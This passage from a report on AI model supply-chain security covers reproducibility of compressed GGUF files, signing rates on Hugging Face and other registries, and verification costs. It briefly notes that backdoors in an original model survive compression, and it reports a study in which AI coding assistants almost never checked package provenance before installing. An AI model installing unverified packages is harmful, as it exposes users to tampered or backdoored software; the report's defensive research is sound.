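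One check is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable model files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process exactly. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible in its regular tests.

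The files can sometimes be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five did on another. The missing details were a compiler setting that affects how the computer rounds its calculations and, for some models, how strongly to compress each part. A single compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure.

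Even an exact match shows only that the compression was faithful, so any backdoor in the original model is probably in the compressed copy too.

### How many models are signed

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted digital signatures on Hugging Face in 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes to the models it examined, or less than 0.1%, and Hugging Face's site confirmed only 296 of those signatures as valid. These were signatures on individual changes, an older method than OpenSSF's. There appears to be no newer count for the whole hub.

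Some large publishers now sign all their new models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* reports that IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 language models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system, tested by Google's model hub, Kaggle, that signs models automatically when users upload them. That would make signing much easier, but an automatic signature proves only which account uploaded the model.

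A hub's rules probably affect how many publishers sign their files more than publicity about attacks does. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures. Publishers there signed 97.1% of files in 2023, although only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing rates in the registries they studied. Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing at the time.

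Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that operators who run models on servers still have to set up these checks by hand. In Kliukovkin's test, calculating the hashes for these checks during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

AI coding assistants are unlikely to fill this gap unless told to. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) studied ordinary software packages and found that assistants looked at provenance information before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials. They never ran a command to verify it.
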